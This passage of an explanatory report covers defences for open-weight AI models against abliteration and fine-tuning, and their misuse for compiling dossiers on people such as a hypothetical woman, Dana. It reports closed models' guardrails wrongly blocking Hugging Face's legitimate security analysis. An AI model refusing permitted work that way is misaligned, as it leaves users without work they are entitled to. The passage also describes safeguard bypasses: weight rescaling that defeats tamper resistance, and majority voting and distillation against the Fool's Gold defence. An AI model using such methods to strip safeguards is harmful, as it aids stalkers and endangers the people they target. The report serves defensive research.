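Defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps and a training set with only 2% harmful examples. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help a hospital that would otherwise weaken a model's refusals by accident. It does little to protect Dana Whitlock, because the man looking for her can download a model that someone more determined has already altered.

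### Building safety into early training

Safety pretraining begins by changing the text from which a model first learns language. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, one small model kept most of its refusals after abliteration. Its developers had filtered out unsafe text, rewritten unsafe passages as educational ones, tagged harmful text, and added conversations in which the model refuses.

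The version with only the filtering and rewriting refused the most harmful requests before abliteration, but answered many of them afterwards. A high refusal rate on release is therefore a poor guide to whether the refusals will survive abliteration. Agnihotri and colleagues think the combined version did better because its training spread the signs of harm across many features of the model, leaving no single direction to remove.

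They tried only one recipe for abliteration, and someone who fine-tuned the model might have more success. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the same safety-pretraining project and found that filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Resistance to abliteration alone would still be useful, because abliterated models outnumber those altered by other methods on Hugging Face, according to research from a US counterterrorism centre cited by WXXI News.

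Even a refusal that nobody could remove might never be triggered by a man who split his search for Dana into harmless-looking steps.

### Leaving material out of the training data

A model can't reproduce a fact it never learned. O'Brien's team tested this idea with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They listed specialist terms and, in the stricter version of their filter, removed every document that contained at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the text in the main phase of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text.

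The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics and showed no loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat text, over ten times as many as the defences that developers add after training could resist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this result in its case for curating training data.

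In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute what the resistance means. Some parts of a language model multiply two numbers together, so an attacker can make one eight times larger and the other eight times smaller without changing the output. For example, 6 × 2 and 48 × 0.25 both equal 12. If fine-tuning then adds 0.1 to the second number, the product rises by 0.6 in the first case and by 4.8 in the second. The two models therefore learn at different speeds, even though they give identical answers on release.

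Rosati and colleagues rescaled O'Brien's filtered model in this way and fine-tuned it for 293 steps. It then answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, close to the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5%. On questions it had not trained on, the rescaled model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, 54.0% against 60.0%, though each figure is an average of only three runs. Filtering may still slow an attacker, but by less than the original experiment suggested.

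The bigger difficulty in preventing dossiers is that a model can use facts from its prompt that it never learned in training. The filtered models answered questions well when O'Brien's team gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second defence, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, prevented this. But every defence the team tested failed when they combined the abstracts with fine-tuning.

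O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find such facts without a model. This is less reassuring for dossiers, because each page may be easy to find and the model's contribution is to connect them. The model sees Dana's newsletter and running routes only when someone fetches them, and it can use them with ordinary reading and comparing skills that no developer would want to remove. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It probably wouldn't work for the skill of comparing texts, which a model likely learns from nearly all of them.

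Training data can also contain personal details, and filtering them out could prevent some leaks. Some of the models in *AgentDoxx*, for example, named people without web access, using what they had learned in training. A model that was never trained on a person's phone number could not recite it, even with its refusals removed. Filtering matters more for open-weight models because a developer can't correct downloaded copies if the person later asks for the number to be removed.

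Personal details are harder to filter than specialist biology, though. Phone numbers and identity numbers have recognisable formats, but names, jobs and home towns appear in almost every news story. A filter that dropped every document containing them would also drop much of what a model is meant to learn. Filtering would mainly help people whose details appear often online, whereas a model has probably learned very little about Dana.

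### Making altered models unreliable

In *Fool's Gold*, published in August 2026, Russinovich assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals, and tries to make the answers they get unreliable. The training simulates abliteration and teaches the model, in that state, to write fluent answers with a critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or a temperature. Separate training keeps the unaltered model's refusals and ordinary answers largely unchanged. O'Brien's team had tried the simpler method of training models on false biology documents and found no convincing benefit.

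Russinovich tested the defence on eight models with requests for chemical and biological procedures. Another model judged whether each answer contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. Seven of the eight met the targets set in advance. After abliteration, between 51% and 90% of their answers had such a flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. An attacker can't easily tell which answers are wrong, and testing them in a laboratory is slow and expensive.

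The defence has several gaps:

- An attacker can ask the same question 64 times and keep the commonest value for each detail. This recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on one model, but 62.5% on another.
- An attacker can fine-tune the model on another uncensored model's answers. With 100 examples, this cut the share of flawed answers on one model from 83% to 30%.
- The false answers don't appear if someone gets past the refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, because the weights are unchanged.

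Russinovich's claims also exclude attackers who have an independent source of correct facts. For someone compiling a dossier, a search tool is such a source. The man looking for Dana could compare the model's answer with the page it came from, or drive past the house. The falsehoods the model was trained to give might not even appear, since they showed up mainly in step-by-step procedures and hardly affected requests for persuasive writing.

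The defence ruins an experiment by giving a false temperature, but if it did work for dossiers, it could hurt somebody else, because a false address may belong to another family.

### Restricting the data

Protections applied to the data don't depend on which model someone uses or whether it still refuses harmful requests. No study appears to have compared these protections, so the table is based on inference from the experiments and cases already described.

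| Limit | Effect on a lone person looking for Dana | Effect on a state with its own records |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and scraping detection | Almost none on a few page views, but they slow a search through thousands of accounts | None on its own records; they slow collection from foreign sites |
| Deletion by data brokers | Removes a cheap source of her address | None on government registers |
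| Text anonymisation | Removes clues that he would need | Little, if phone or account records already identify the writer |
| Hosting sites' rules | May keep a casual user from finding an altered model | None; it can alter or train its own |

A rate limit caps how many pages one visitor can open in a given time. If a forum allowed each account to view 500 profiles a day, one account would need 178 days to copy 89,000 profiles, about the number of candidates in the largest test by Lermen and colleagues. Someone with 100 accounts could finish in under two days, so the forum also needs to detect accounts that behave alike. Neither measure would stop the man who already suspects that Dana uses a particular running app, because he opens only one profile.

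Targeting data brokers is a better way to protect people from someone like him. Deleting a listing from a people-search site also stops chatbots such as Grok from finding the address there.

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for requests at least every 45 days and keep deleting new data about the same person. This addresses Ella's problem of her name returning to people-search sites. But the law exempts information lawfully available from government records, which could include an old planning notice. It also doesn't cover a school newsletter or a running app's public routes, because neither the school nor the app is a broker.

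Laws on data brokers do little against a government that wants to profile its own residents. The Malian and Iranian systems rely on phone and identity records that no broker supplies. Such laws matter more when a state is looking for people abroad. A 2024 US law forbids brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control, though a buyer could try to conceal its identity by using an intermediary.

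Text anonymisation removes identifying details before publication. Masking names and places isn't enough, as Li and Lermen's team showed with Anthropic's redacted interviews. A more thorough editor would also generalise the clues, for example by changing "physiotherapist" to "health worker" and leaving out the canal near Dana's old flat. Tests on Reddit accounts support this, since people who had revealed less were much harder to match. But removing details makes the text less useful, and a scientist's account of her research may mean little without the research. Anonymisation also can't change copies that others have already saved.

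### What hosting sites can do

Most people who want an uncensored model use one that someone else has made. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. Because the model passes through a hosting site, the site could check customers' identities, monitor how models spread or remove altered ones.

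Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies, partly because there are so many. Testing how each one behaves after further alteration would take a great deal of computing. According to research that Tse and colleagues cite, people often upload altered copies of a model without the original developer's restrictions on use.

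Tools that compare weights can help by inferring which original model an altered copy came from, even if its uploader has renamed it. Other tools hide a watermark in the weights. A determined person can defeat both, and knowing where a model came from doesn't reveal who is using it.

It is also unclear which models a site should remove. Hugging Face lists thousands of models as abliterated, so it evidently doesn't remove models for that label alone. Banning them would inconvenience security testers and researchers as well as stalkers. A ban might deter people who would give up if they couldn't find such a model, but others could make one in minutes with free software such as Heretic. Companies that rent out altered models are easier to regulate, because they have customers, servers and payment records.

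### The dispute over releasing weights

The first argument against releasing the weights of the most capable models is that the developer loses control of them. A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but if an open model turns out to be unusually good at tracing people, its developer can neither withdraw it nor learn who is using it that way. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that frontier open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this.

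Supporters of open weights answer that defenders need these models too. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models help people find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* supports this argument with an example. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' guardrails wrongly flagged the analysis as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

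Running a model locally keeps a hospital's files private, but it also hides the questions a man asks about Dana every night.

Much of what outsiders know about refusals also depends on open weights. Arditi's team found the refusal direction by inspecting models' activations, and Hossain's team tested developers' defences without asking permission. If every model were closed, the public would rely far more on companies' own accounts of how well their guardrails work.

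The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently a greater danger to innovation and liberty than open models are to security. Widely available models make it harder for a government or a few companies to decide what people may ask, but they are also available to governments such as Mali's.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to model weights would push the problem into less visible places. It compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, rather than to uranium centrifuges. It therefore recommends controls on computer chips, with civil-liberties safeguards. Such controls may work for the largest models, but compiling dossiers doesn't require those, and a model that runs on a laptop needs no special chips.

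Staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, is a middle option between a ban and immediate release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote their framework, released GLM-5.3 this way. Selected security partners tested it first, other customers then used it on hosted servers, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders time to prepare, but it did not stop Abliteration.ai from later renting out an altered version.

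*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also takes a middle position, arguing that developers who publish weights should accept that being open includes investing in lasting safeguards. It acknowledges that such safeguards are still at an early stage.

How much a new release adds to the danger depends on what people can already get. Tse and colleagues reason that if cheap models can do the same thing, the extra risk is small, although small increases can add up over many releases. Open-weight models were already among the best at naming people in *AgentDoxx*. Withholding the next model would therefore do little to protect people whom existing models can identify, but it might protect those whose clues are too subtle for today's models.

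Developers may not even ask this question about dossiers. The red lines that Tse and colleagues adopt for deciding when to suspend a release cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI, but not compiling information about individuals.

### Legal duties and proposals

A company may train a model, someone else may remove its refusals, a site may host the altered version, and a user may cause harm with it. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled which of them is responsible.

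The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, even if the weights are open. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the changes significantly affect its generality, abilities or systemic risk. Abliteration hardly changes a model's abilities, so the person who does it may fall outside the rule. As a rough threshold, the European Commission's guidelines suggest that the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, and abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that.

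California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a dossier that led to one person's murder would not qualify.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would apply a similar framework nationwide. According to thezvi, the first text included an emergency power to shut down models. Such an order could stop a hosted service but not a copy on someone's laptop. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Like two other major proposals, it would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

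China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has recommended that model developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks of downloaded models. These are only guidelines, so a person who ignores a model's licence can ignore them too.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models share legal responsibility for foreseeable harm. The proposal builds on the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would be more likely to affect a paid service than a hobbyist who uploads an abliterated model.

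Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes giving American laboratories the protection from competition law that they want so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would increase the supply of open models. The rationale is that developers otherwise turn to Chinese models, which independent tests have found easier to jailbreak. Whether the proposal helped people like Dana would depend on whether the evaluators included dossier compilation in their tests.

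Laws against stalking and harassment apply to the user whichever model he runs. But if he used a local model, the police would need to examine his computer or obtain records from the websites he searched.
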